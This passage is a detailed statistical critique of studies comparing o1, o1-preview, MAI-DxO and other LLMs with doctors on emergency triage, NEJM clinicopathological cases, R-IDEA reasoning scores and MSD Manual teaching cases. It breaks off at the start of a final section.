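Another experiment suggests that an LLM's accuracy can depend heavily on who supplies the information. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which Bean and colleagues gave adults common medical scenarios and had them decide whether and where to seek care, some with an LLM's help. The LLM was accurate when it worked on the scenarios alone, but much less so when participants supplied the information. Participants left things out or misunderstood the answers,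 and the LLM sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or responded inconsistently to similar symptoms. The participants were not triage nurses, so the drop is weak evidence about o1's accuracy inside a hospital. But it is a good reason not to expect o1 to reach 67 percent accuracy when patients type in their symptoms at home.

### Why the lead narrowed at admission

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique also posted as an online letter at *Science*, Allen Li (2026) considers the emergency test the best part of the paper. The doctors and the model had the same patients, and the raters didn't know whose lists they were scoring. But Li concludes from the results that AI has an edge when information is sparse and loses it as more comes in. o1 led the two doctors by 12 and 17 percentage points at triage, but by admission, when only the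 amount of information had changed, its lead over Physician 1 was no longer significant. He adds that no clinical decision depends on the triage differential alone, because doctors go on to examine the patient and order tests.

At triage, o1 included a correct or very close diagnosis anywhere on its list for 67.1 percent of patients. Li mistakenly writes that it put the correct diagnosis "at the top of the differential" for that share. The correct reading fits his broader argument that the paper's scoring rewards listing many possibilities, although the limit of five diagnoses leaves much less room for that here than in the other experiments.

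Li's explanation doesn't fit the timing very well. If o1's advantage came from handling sparse information well, it should have shrunk once the emergency physicians' notes, laboratory results and imaging reports came in, but the average lead narrowed only at admission.

Panthagani's explanation, that the internists improved once they had the kind of notes they usually read, fits the timing better. They know what to look for in admission notes. But those notes also contain the admitting doctor's opinion, which could have produced the same improvement, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

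The gap may also have narrowed partly because a higher scorer has fewer failures left to correct. After the emergency physician's evaluation, o1 was still failing on 21 patients, Physician 1 on 29 and Physician 2 on 36. With the admission notes, o1's total rose by seven, or 33 percent of its remaining failures. Both physicians' totals rose by 13, which was 45 percent of Physician 1's remaining failures and 36 percent of Physician 2's. By this measure, only Physician 1 improved noticeably more than o1.

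Odds ratios make a similar allowance for high scores. Each participant's odds are successes divided by failures, and the ratio below is o1's odds divided by the doctor's. A ratio of 1 would mean o1 and the doctor did equally well.

| Touchpoint | o1 against Physician 1 | o1 against Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Admission | 1.2 | 1.9 |

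o1 did about as well against Physician 2 at admission as at triage. Only its lead over Physician 1 shrank, and one doctor catching up by a few patients is weak evidence for any theory about AI and information. Li also goes too far in calling o1 and the doctors "equivalent" at admission, because a non-significant difference doesn't show equivalence. A test with both internists and emergency physicians would be more informative. If specialty explains why the lead shrank, the emergency physicians should do relatively better at the first two touchpoints and the internists at admission.

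Li's remark about clinical decisions is mostly right, but how long a patient waits does depend almost entirely on the triage information. If o1 listed a blood clot as a possible diagnosis, the patient might be seen sooner. Brodeur and colleagues say that the need for a correct decision is most urgent at triage, but they didn't test whether o1's lists would have changed anyone's place in the queue.

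### Patients outside the sample

Wei Xing, who complained that the paper doesn't analyse where o1 fails, also told the Science Media Centre that the 76 patients came from "a single elite academic centre". Finding out where o1 fails would take many more than 76 patients. If o1 succeeded for 67 percent of English speakers at triage but only 50 percent of everyone else, that would be a serious failing. Researchers would need about 130 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages.

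Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, said that good results on Boston case vignettes show little about how a model would do with an elderly Londoner with a head injury. Faisal leads a project to build a health model on British and European data, so he has an interest in this argument. The emergency department test used real patients, but they were also in Boston. Other hospitals have different patients, and their nurses may write shorter triage notes, which would give the model less information. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that performance may vary with the diagnosis, the patient and the place.

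The sample left out all patients the emergency department sent home. If a doctor mistook a heart attack for heartburn and discharged the patient, that patient could not be in the sample. This is one of the worst mistakes an emergency department can make, and a second opinion might prevent it, but the experiment provides no evidence on whether o1 would have caught it.

The sample also can't show how often o1 would raise false alarms. Most patients who go home have nothing dangerous, and an AI that suggested a torn aorta for each of them could lead many to get scans they didn't need. According to Angelo, Brodeur said that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good.

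Final diagnoses are harder to get for people who go home, but a study that followed patients from arrival could contact them a few weeks later and find out what had been wrong.

### A second opinion on paper

Gustavo Carneiro objected to the press release's phrase "emergency room decisions" and stressed that the experiment involved neither making real-time decisions nor managing patients. Emergency care also includes examining people, coordinating a team and taking responsibility for what happens. Brodeur and colleagues largely agree, and call the second-opinion task a "proof of concept". Rodman told Narang that the study shows the models' diagnostic performance holds up with real clinical data, not just in tests based on vignettes. He added that this doesn't mean deploying a model would improve patient care.

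That is a modest claim, and the experiment supports it fairly well. For a second opinion, though, whether o1 is right about the patients the doctor gets wrong matters more than whether it scores higher than the doctor. The published triage totals don't show how often that happened. The number of patients diagnosed correctly by o1, Physician 1 or both could be anywhere from 51, if o1 was right whenever the doctor was, to all 76, if they never failed on the same patient.

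Even the lower figure would be nine more patients than Physician 1 diagnosed correctly alone. But to get this benefit, the doctor would have to recognise whether o1's list was better or worse than their own without knowing the final diagnosis. o1's list was wrong for 25 patients at triage, and a doctor who trusted it too much could drop a correct diagnosis for one of those patients. The two internists never saw o1's lists, so the experiment doesn't show how often a doctor using them would gain or lose a correct diagnosis.

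## Published diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine

The emergency test had only 76 patients and two doctors, so Brodeur and colleagues used published cases to get larger numbers. They gave o1-preview all 143 diagnostic clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) that the NEJM published from 2021 to September 2024, and asked it first for a list of possible diagnoses and then which tests to do next. It did very well, but the same answers have several different accuracy figures, and most of the solutions may have been in the model's training data.

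### What a case contains

A CPC begins by presenting the patient's symptoms, history, examination findings and early test results. o1-preview had to reason through the case from this information, as an expert called the discussant does in the article. Further tests and the final diagnosis come later in the article.

The cases are hard partly because each involves many events. Buckley and colleagues split 377 cases into separate events, about eight per case, such as three months of illness at home before admission. The series also favours rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones. In the Microsoft study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) collected 304 consecutive cases with diagnoses ranging from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn with a biologically active tumour.

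In some ways a CPC is easier to diagnose than a real patient. Anyone who knows the series can guess that the answer won't be a common illness with its usual symptoms, and an emergency doctor gets no such hint. Normal findings can also hint at the diagnosis. If a case mentions that there were no swollen lymph nodes, some doctor thought they were worth checking for. When Buckley and colleagues removed the normal findings, models named the right diagnosis first in only 2 to 3 percent fewer cases, so this kind of hint doesn't explain much of the models' success.

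### Four ways to count a success

The table shows the main results. The numbers of cases in brackets follow from the percentages that Brodeur and colleagues report.

| What counts as a success | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in first place | 143 | 52% (about 74) | not compared |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list | 143 | 78.3% (112) | not compared |
| Correct, very close or potentially helpful diagnosis in the list | 143 | 97.9% (140) | not compared |
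| Correct or very close diagnosis in the list | 70, from 2021 and 2022 | 88.6% (62) | 72.9% (51) |

The first three rows describe the same 143 answers. About 38 of them met the standard in the second row but not the first, as in the *Erysipelothrix* case, where o1-preview listed anthrax first and the true infection third. Another 28 lists had only a near miss, and three had nothing useful.

The 97.9 percent includes diagnoses that only might have helped, which score 3 on the Bond scale. By that standard, GPT-4 also solved the *Erysipelothrix* case. The 88.6 percent in the last row uses the stricter standard of the emergency test, although the lists scored there could have more than five diagnoses. The 52 percent matters most for a doctor who wants a single answer.

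GPT-4's results come from the 2023 study by Kanjee and colleagues, whose prompt the researchers adapted for o1-preview. To compare the two models, Brodeur and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores every case on which both succeeded or both failed. If o1-preview alone succeeded on b cases and GPT-4 alone on c, the usual form of the test is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

GPT-4 solved 51 cases and o1-preview solved 62, a difference of 11. Apparently, o1-preview solved 14 cases that GPT-4 missed and missed three that GPT-4 solved, because no other split with that difference gives the published P value of 0.015.

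The comparison has two weaknesses, though. The raters knew they were scoring o1-preview, and the NEJM had published all 70 cases before o1-preview's training data ended in October 2023. GPT-4 is older, so its training data could have included fewer of the solutions.

### A case that GPT-4 missed

In an earlier version of the paper, Brodeur and colleagues print both models' lists for a patient with Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver. In this rare disease, immune cells called Langerhans cells build up in organs and damage them.

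GPT-4 listed nine possible diagnoses, and the list scored 0. Seven had "eosinophilic" in the name, after the eosinophil, a white blood cell that increases in allergies and some infections. These included eosinophilic pneumonia, as well as lymphoma, metastatic cancer and sarcoidosis, each "with eosinophilic infiltration". The other two were parasitic and fungal infections. GPT-4 seems to have focused on one clue and listed diseases that would explain it.

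o1-preview named Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung, with disease elsewhere in the body, as the most likely diagnosis. It scored 5. Its list had six other diagnoses, and all six were also on GPT-4's list in some form. One of them, Churg-Strauss syndrome, is simply the older name for GPT-4's first choice. So the two models had nearly the same set of diseases in mind, and the whole difference between 0 and 5 came from one entry.

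The researchers chose this case and two others to show o1-preview succeeding where GPT-4 failed. They don't print any of the five cases on which GPT-4 had the higher Bond score. The two models tied on 48 cases, and o1-preview scored higher on 17.

### The comparison with doctors

The comparison with doctors covers the 101 cases that also appear in the study by McDuff and colleagues at Google. In that study, 20 clinicians worked through 302 NEJM cases, with two clinicians on each case. Each clinician first listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised the list using either search tools alone or search tools plus Google's LLM. The unaided lists included the right diagnosis among the first ten entries for 33.6 percent of cases, while the lists revised with search tools alone did so for 44.4 percent.

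Brodeur and colleagues report that o1-preview beat the doctors on the 101 shared cases, both on its first diagnosis and on its first ten, and give the scores in a supplementary table. The percentages above cover all 302 cases, so they aren't exactly the doctors' scores on the shared cases, but they suggest that the gap was large. The doctors' low scores aren't surprising, because McDuff's clinicians took whatever case came next, while a CPC discussant often has special knowledge of the kind of illness in question, has time to prepare, and can read up on it.

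### Had the model seen the answers?

If memorised solutions had raised o1-preview's score, the model should have done worse on cases published after its training data ended. Brodeur and colleagues found that its accuracy was 79.8 percent on cases published before the cutoff and 73.5 percent on later ones, which was not a statistically significant difference (P = 0.59).

Those percentages fit 87 of 109 earlier cases and 25 of 34 later ones, which add up to the 112 of 143 in the table. With only 34 later cases, the test could easily have missed a real effect. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two percentages is

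(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The estimated advantage on the older cases is 6.3 ± 16.6 percentage points, so the results are compatible with anything from a 23-point advantage to a 10-point disadvantage.

If memorisation had raised o1-preview's accuracy from 65 to 80 percent, the distortion would have been serious. But with 109 cases on one side of the cutoff and 34 on the other, the researchers would have had only about a 40 percent chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80 percent chance, they would have needed about 138 cases on each side. The NEJM published 143 suitable cases in three and three-quarter years. At that rate, collecting 138 new ones would take more than three and a half years, and the model would be out of use by then.

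The score on the later cases is more reassuring than the P value. o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 25 of those 34 cases, although its main training data is very unlikely to have included their solutions. The 95 percent confidence interval is 57 to 85 percent, using the same Wilson formula as for the emergency patients. Even the low end is well above the score of McDuff's clinicians, though they worked on different cases.

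Later work found similar results. Buckley and colleagues found that other models did about as well on newer CPCs as on older ones. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent of their 304 cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and the models tended to do better on these than on the full set. Memorisation may have raised o1-preview's score of 78.3 percent somewhat, but it probably doesn't account for most of it.

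### Choosing the next test

After o1-preview had given its list of possible diagnoses, the researchers asked in the same conversation, "What diagnostic tests would you order next given this differential?" Two doctors then compared its plan with what the hospital had done. They gave 2 points for a nearly identical plan, 1 for a plan that would have helped or reached the diagnosis by another test, and 0 for an unhelpful one. The scoring left out seven cases in which asking for a next test made no sense.

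Brodeur and colleagues report that 119 of the remaining 136 plans (87.5 percent) got the top mark, 15 (11 percent) were rated helpful and 2 (1.5 percent) were rated unhelpful. No doctors did this task, so there is no human score to compare with these results.

The two doctors who rated the plans agreed on 113 of 130, but their low kappa of 0.26 means they mostly didn't pick out the same weak ones. Only 17 plans got less than the top mark in the final scores, and the doctors had disagreed on that same number. Their ratings are good evidence that both liked most of the plans, but poor evidence about which ones were flawed.

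### Thirty tests for one patient

The prompt to o1-preview did not limit the number of tests. In a case of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, the hospital's first diagnostic test was a CT scan of the small intestine with contrast. It showed at least 20 centimetres of thickened, inflamed bowel.

o1-preview also thought Crohn's disease the most likely diagnosis. According to the earlier version by Brodeur and colleagues, it proposed a plan with 30 entries, several of which combined two or more tests, and consultations with four kinds of specialist. The plan included a colonoscopy, an MRI scan of the bowel and an ordinary abdominal CT, all of them reasonable. But it also had blood tests for Lyme disease and leptospirosis, a panel for autoimmune disease, joint imaging and, "if indicated", a bone marrow biopsy. It listed one group of blood proteins twice. The raters scored the plan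 as helpful.

That is hard to dispute, since several of the tests would have led to the diagnosis. But ordering all the tests would burden the patient for very little extra information, and some would probably give false alarms. If 30 independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly coming back abnormal, a patient with none of the diseases tested for has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰). The scoring did not account for these drawbacks or for cost.

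A long plan didn't guarantee a good score. For a patient with confusion from excess ammonia in the blood, o1-preview proposed 20 tests, starting with one for protein loss through the gut, but never mentioned measuring ammonia, and it scored 0. Some long plans did deserve full marks. In a case of bone disease caused by a tumour, o1-preview's 14 entries included the hormone level, the urine calculation and the type of scan that the hospital had used to make the diagnosis, and the extra entries didn't lower its score.

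Allen Li's complaint that the study rewards listing many possibilities therefore applies strongly to the test plans but less to the diagnoses. In the three cases for which the researchers print both models' answers, GPT-4 missed the diagnosis even though its lists were longer, with nine, ten and nine entries to o1-preview's seven, eight and seven. The 52 percent figure counts only the first diagnosis, so a longer list can't raise it.

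### CPC-Bench and Dr. CaBot

Much of the same team has since turned the NEJM's archive into a larger test. CPC-Bench, by Buckley and colleagues, has 47,648 questions in ten tasks, drawn from 7,102 CPCs going back to 1923. Besides diagnosis and test plans, the tasks include reading medical images, finding the article that supports a claim, and giving the evidence for and against each possible disease. An LLM marks many of the answers. On lists of diagnoses that doctors had also marked, its marks matched the doctors' 86 percent of the time.

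The benchmark doesn't penalize long test plans. A plan gets full marks if it includes the tests the hospital performed, so a model that ordered every available test would get a perfect score.

The team also built Dr. CaBot, a system that writes the discussant's whole argument. In most of the experiments, it ran on o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. Dr. CaBot first finds two similar past cases and imitates the style of the experts' discussions. It then searches a database of 1.6 million article abstracts up to 25 times and writes its own discussion with references. It can also turn the discussion into a slide show, with narration that includes filler words such as "uh" and "um".

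Five internal medicine doctors read 31 pairs of discussions, each with one by the AI system Dr. CaBot and one by the NEJM's expert. They identified the source correctly for 26 percent of the texts, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing, so they often mistook the AI for the human. One doctor credited Dr. CaBot with "human speech patterns" and saw "AI speech patterns" in the expert's text. The doctors also rated Dr. CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification, references and how engaging they were. Judging the discussions this way fits the purpose of a clinicopathological conference (CPC) better than counting right answers, but persuasive writing could be a hazard when the diagnosis is wrong.

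On the text tasks in CPC-Bench, Dr. CaBot scored 81 percent and plain o3 scored 76 percent. The literature search helped most with finding references, doubling the score from 27 to 54 percent. On tasks with images, the two systems scored 68 and 67 percent. Several tasks have no large group of doctors for comparison.

Buckley and colleagues also tried Dr. CaBot, this time running on GPT-5.4, on referral letters for 72 patients whose illnesses other doctors had failed to diagnose. It named the specific disease or gene for 46 of them (64 percent). For most of the 72, though, the answer counted as correct was only the leading suggestion of the specialists who reviewed the records, and some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. Given 26 letters that didn't, Dr. CaBot named it for eight (31 percent), which is still useful for patients who have gone so long without an answer.

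### A test that charges for every scan

A hospital doctor doesn't get the whole case at once and has to decide what to find out. Microsoft built its Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) around that decision. As Nori and colleagues describe it, a doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a CPC patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A second LLM, the "gatekeeper", has the complete case and reveals only the findings specifically requested. If the doctor or AI system orders a test that the real hospital never did, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would reveal that they were on the wrong track. Doctors checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

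A third LLM grades the final diagnosis, and the benchmark adds up the cost of the visits and tests. Each visit for questions and examination costs $300, and tests cost what a large American health system charges. A plan like the one for the Crohn's patient is therefore expensive.

Microsoft's own entrant is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that leads a single LLM through a fixed procedure. The LLM plays five doctors in turn:

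- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and against expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist checks the test names and the consistency of the reasoning.

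After this debate the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

*Science* published the study on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of the 304 CPCs. Doctors scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO scored 81 percent at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

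MAI-DxO's 83 percent isn't directly comparable with any of o1-preview's figures. MAI-DxO had to give a single diagnosis, which is harder than listing several possibilities. But it could order the biopsy or blood test that proves the diagnosis, while o1-preview had to answer before seeing that result.

The 2025 version of the study gives more detail on cost. Its AI results cover the 304 cases, and its results for doctors cover the latest 56. All the AI results are with o3, except those for GPT-4o.

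| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 was very accurate but spent more than twice as much as the doctors, which fits the impression from the Crohn's case that reasoning models order too many tests when cost isn't considered. With a budget, MAI-DxO kept that accuracy at less than a third of o3's cost. The extra tests apparently weren't needed for the diagnosis, and instructions could reduce them.

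One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 on its own suspected that antibiotics were the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered from the start that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, asked about it, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The Chinese technology site DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a similar case from the *Science* paper, in which a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disease. MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

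For the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors from the United States and Britain. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They typed their questions to the gatekeeper and had no time limit, but could not use search engines, LLMs or other online medical information. The researchers sensibly wanted to keep them from finding the published solutions, but the ban also took away resources that any doctor would use for a case like this. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41 percent right.

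Judging by the 36 percent in *Science*, references seem to raise doctors' scores by about 14 points. That figure is the fairer one to compare with MAI-DxO's 83 percent, but it still describes generalists working alone. In a hospital they would call a specialist, and as EconoTimes noted, Microsoft didn't test specialist teams. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with individual doctors or with a whole hospital. For a CPC, the hospital seems the right comparison, because it took a hospital to solve the case originally.

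Like the Boston emergency sample, the CPCs can't show how often a system would raise false alarms. The *Science* paper adds more typical emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO's gains depend heavily on the underlying model and are limited in emergency cases. If so, most of MAI-DxO's lead over doctors on those cases probably came from the underlying model, and the panel of five added little.

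## Written clinical reasoning and diagnoses that must not be missed

A high Bond score means that the right disease was on the list, regardless of the reasoning. To test o1-preview's explanations of its diagnoses, Brodeur and colleagues gave it 20 cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients for assessing clinical reasoning. Almost all of its explanations got full marks, a far higher share than the doctors' did. The researchers also counted how many dangerous conditions it considered at triage, and on this measure it did not clearly do better than anyone it was compared with.

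### Four stages for each patient

The CPCs tend to involve rare diseases, but these cases start from common problems such as a sore throat, a headache, a cough or chest pain, according to MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*. Each case has four stages: the triage information (the patient's complaint and vital signs), the review of systems (the patient's answers to questions about other symptoms), the physical examination, and the results of tests and scans.

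At each of the four stages in 20 cases, o1-preview had to write a short summary of the patient's problem, a ranked differential diagnosis and a justification for it, which made 80 answers in total.

The doctors' answers come from an earlier study by much of the same team, *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024). According to the hospital's own account, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024), 21 attending physicians and 18 residents each worked through one case, with instructions to write out and justify a differential diagnosis at each stage. GPT-4 did all 20 cases with the same instructions, and Brodeur and colleagues adapted its prompts for o1-preview.

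### What earns a perfect score

Both studies used the Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) score, which rates the reasoning in a doctor's notes on a 10-point scale. Schaye, Miller and colleagues introduced it in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* because they wanted a reliable way to give trainee doctors feedback. IDEA stands for the score's four parts: interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of the leading diagnosis, and alternatives explained.

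A weak note on the hypothetical woman with the blood clot might read: "61-year-old woman with chest pain and shortness of breath. Probably cardiac or pulmonary. Will get ECG and scan."

A strong one might read: "61-year-old woman, three weeks after knee surgery, with two hours of chest pain, shortness of breath and acute hypoxia. Pulmonary embolism is most likely, given the recent surgery and swollen calf. A heart attack is less likely, because her ECG and troponin are normal. A torn aorta is unlikely but would be dangerous." (Hypoxia is a lack of oxygen, and troponin is a blood marker of heart damage.)

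| Part | How a note earns points | Weak note | Strong note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (0 to 4) | One point each for the main complaint, key risk factors, time course and precise medical terms | 1 | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis (0 to 2) | One for a vague category or an implied ranking, two for named diseases in a clear order | 1 | 2 |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis (0 to 2) | One for a single supporting fact, two for more | 0 | 2 |
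| Alternatives explained (0 to 2) | The same, for at least one alternative | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 2 | 10 |

None of these points depends on the diagnosis being right. A note that put a heart attack first, and gave two facts for it and two against a clot, could also score 10. When Schaye and colleagues developed the scale, they didn't have the patients' full records, so they judged whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They expected a supervising doctor to judge both.

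### Nearly perfect scores

o1-preview scored a perfect 10 on 78 of its 80 answers, significantly more than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents (P < 0.0001 for each). The table adds the median scores for the other three groups from Mitchell and the share of their answers with incorrect reasoning from MDedge.

| | Perfect scores | Median score | Answers with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
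| o1-preview | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 10 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 (59%) | 10 | 13.8% |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 (35%) | 9 | 12.5% |
| Residents | 16 of 72 (22%) | 8 | 2.8% |

The median attending answer scored 9 out of 10. Counting only perfect scores treats a 9 as a failure, which makes a small difference in the notes look large. Schaye and colleagues set the threshold for high-quality documentation at 6, and most of the doctors' answers met it.

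It also makes the comparison sensitive to how strict the raters were. The two internists who rated o1-preview's answers agreed on 79 of the 80, with a kappa of 0.89, so they applied the scale consistently. But neither co-authored the 2024 study, and different people probably scored the doctors. Slightly more generous raters could have given 10s to many of the doctors' answers that scored 9. The same raters should have scored a mixture of old and new answers without knowing who had written them.

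The small number of doctors is a smaller problem. The 80 attending answers came from about 20 people, who gave four each, and someone who habitually leaves out alternative diagnoses will lose points at every stage. But chance would be a poor explanation for o1-preview's lead even if each attending counted only once. If seven of 20 attendings reached a perfect score and o1-preview reached it on at least 19 of the same cases, the P value would still be about 0.002 or less.

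### Good notes and good thinking

The last column of the table is a better reason for caution. Residents had the fewest perfect scores and the fewest answers with incorrect reasoning. GPT-4 had the highest median score of the three groups, but it was what Mitchell called "just plain wrong" significantly more often than the residents. Residents may have made fewer mistakes partly because they wrote down fewer reasons. The percentages correspond to about 11 answers with incorrect reasoning by GPT-4, ten by attendings and two by residents, so one attending who went wrong at all four stages could account for four of the ten. Still, a high R-IDEA score doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Brodeur and colleagues don't report how many of o1-preview's answers contained incorrect reasoning. That count would have been more informative than another set of nearly perfect scores.

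A low score doesn't prove poor thinking either. Schaye and colleagues rated 252 real admission notes by 30 trainees at a New York hospital, and the average score was 5.75. The trainees scored 3.4 out of 4 for the summary but only 0.5 out of 2 for explaining alternatives. Schaye and colleagues thought the trainees had probably spent less time on the alternatives, not that they lacked a separate skill. The Boston residents, who were told to justify their lists, had a median score of 8. They were different doctors with different patients, but the gap suggests that scores depend a good deal on whether doctors are asked for their reasons. A busy doctor may rule out a heart attack in seconds and never write down why, while an LLM can easily add another paragraph.

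It is also unclear whether the written reasons led to the diagnosis. o1-preview could have diagnosed a pulmonary embolism because the case resembled others in its training data, then written a justification that fits the textbook. Doctors do something similar when they recognise a disease at once and explain it afterwards. R-IDEA can't show whether the reasons came first, because raters see only the finished text. Researchers could test this by changing a fact the model cites, such as the swollen calf, and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

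The R-IDEA scores show that o1-preview can write an organised, well-argued note at every stage of a case. That is useful in itself, because a doctor can check a stated reason more easily than a bare diagnosis. The scores alone can't support the claim Adam Rodman made to Mitchell in 2024 that the GPT-4 results showed "real reasoning", perhaps better than people's.

### The dangerous diagnoses at triage

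Brodeur and colleagues also measured safety by looking at cannot-miss diagnoses, conditions that could kill or seriously harm the patient if a doctor overlooked them. The 2024 study listed these for each case, and three attending internists had verified the lists. The researchers counted how many of the listed diagnoses o1-preview included in its differential when given only the triage information. If a case had four and o1-preview named three, it scored 0.75.

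o1's median score on cannot-miss diagnoses was 0.92, and the middle half of its scores ran from 0.62 to 1.0. Its scores were not significantly higher than those of GPT-4, the attendings or the residents. MDedge reported that GPT-4 and the doctors had done about equally well on these diagnoses in the 2024 study. That report provides little independent confirmation, because both studies used the same doctors' answers.

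The median of 0.92 is for the share of cannot-miss diagnoses that o1-preview named in each case, not the share it named across all cases. Two of the 20 cases had no cannot-miss diagnoses, so the median is halfway between the ninth and tenth of 18 scores. Those two scores were most likely 1.0 and 0.83 (five out of six). If so, o1-preview named every dangerous condition in nine cases and missed at least one in the other nine. The cases with omissions matter most for a tool meant to catch what a tired doctor forgets, and in about a quarter of the cases o1-preview left out more than a third of the dangerous conditions.

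The score measures what share of the dangerous possible diagnoses o1-preview listed, not how often it would have missed a patient's actual disease. A torn aorta can belong on the list for a patient who turns out to have heartburn, so omitting it would lower the score even though the patient's aorta was intact.

The comparison is also too small to settle much. It has 18 answers each from o1-preview, GPT-4 and the attendings, and 16 from the residents. With n answers in each group and a standard deviation of s, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

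difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n)

If s is 0.25, which is plausible for scores this spread out, 18 answers per group are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. The researchers also corrected for making several comparisons, which guards against false positives but raises the smallest difference they could reliably detect to as much as 0.29.

A difference that large is hard to achieve because scores can't exceed 1. If the doctors averaged 0.75, even a model that named every dangerous condition in every case would lead them by only 0.25. o1-preview might therefore have been better than the doctors, or somewhat worse, without the experiment showing it. To show that they were equally good, researchers would have to decide how large a shortfall is tolerable and then rule out anything larger. For a tolerable shortfall of 0.10, the same formula gives about 98 cases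 per group.

Brodeur and colleagues mention the result among the study's limitations, where they call cannot-miss diagnoses "crucial" and say that o1 did not always improve robustly on earlier models. They don't mention there that o1 also had no significant lead over doctors. In the abstract, they write that the LLM outperformed the physicians "in all experiments". For these 20 cases, that is true of the written reasoning but not of the cannot-miss diagnoses.

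### Why 21 models failed at the early differential

Seventeen days before the *Science* paper appeared, a team at Mass General Brigham, another Harvard-affiliated hospital group, published results that seem to contradict it. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 LLMs on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and included o1.

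Each case is presented in steps, with questions about the differential, tests, final diagnosis and treatment, plus some general medical questions. After each step, the models received the next set of findings, even if they had failed that step. They answered every question three times, producing 16,254 responses in total. Medical students scored these against the manual's answers.

HealthDay (2026) reported that the failure rate was above 80 percent for all 21 models on the early differential and below 40 percent on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on one answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

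The definition of failure explains much of this. The differential questions ask the reader to select from a set of diagnoses, not to list likely diseases. In Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man*, for example, the reader has to select all the diagnoses that "cannot be excluded at this time". A model failed the whole question if it missed one correct option or selected one incorrect option.

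With partial credit, the models were about 75 percent accurate on the differential and 85 to 95 percent accurate on the final diagnosis and treatment, according to the health newsletter Peter Attia MD. If a model judges each option correctly with probability a, and a question has k options, its failure rate is

failure rate = 1 − aᵏ

If a question has six options and a model judges each with 75 percent accuracy, it gets at least one wrong 82 percent of the time. With 92 percent accuracy, the failure rate is 39 percent. Real questions vary in length and a model's errors aren't independent, but the example shows how a 17-point gap in accuracy can become a 43-point gap in failures.

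Rao and colleagues also combined the five kinds of question into a score called PrIME-LLM. They plotted a model's accuracy on five axes, joined the points and divided the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. With accuracies a₁ to a₅, this comes to

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

The score is meant to penalise models that are strong in one area and weak in another. Scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than overall accuracy, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. But the formula multiplies accuracies, so a perfectly balanced model with 0.81 accuracy would score 0.66, and one with 0.90 would score 0.81. Most of the extra spread therefore comes from the multiplication, and uneven performance apparently lowered the scores by only a few points.

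### How both results can be right

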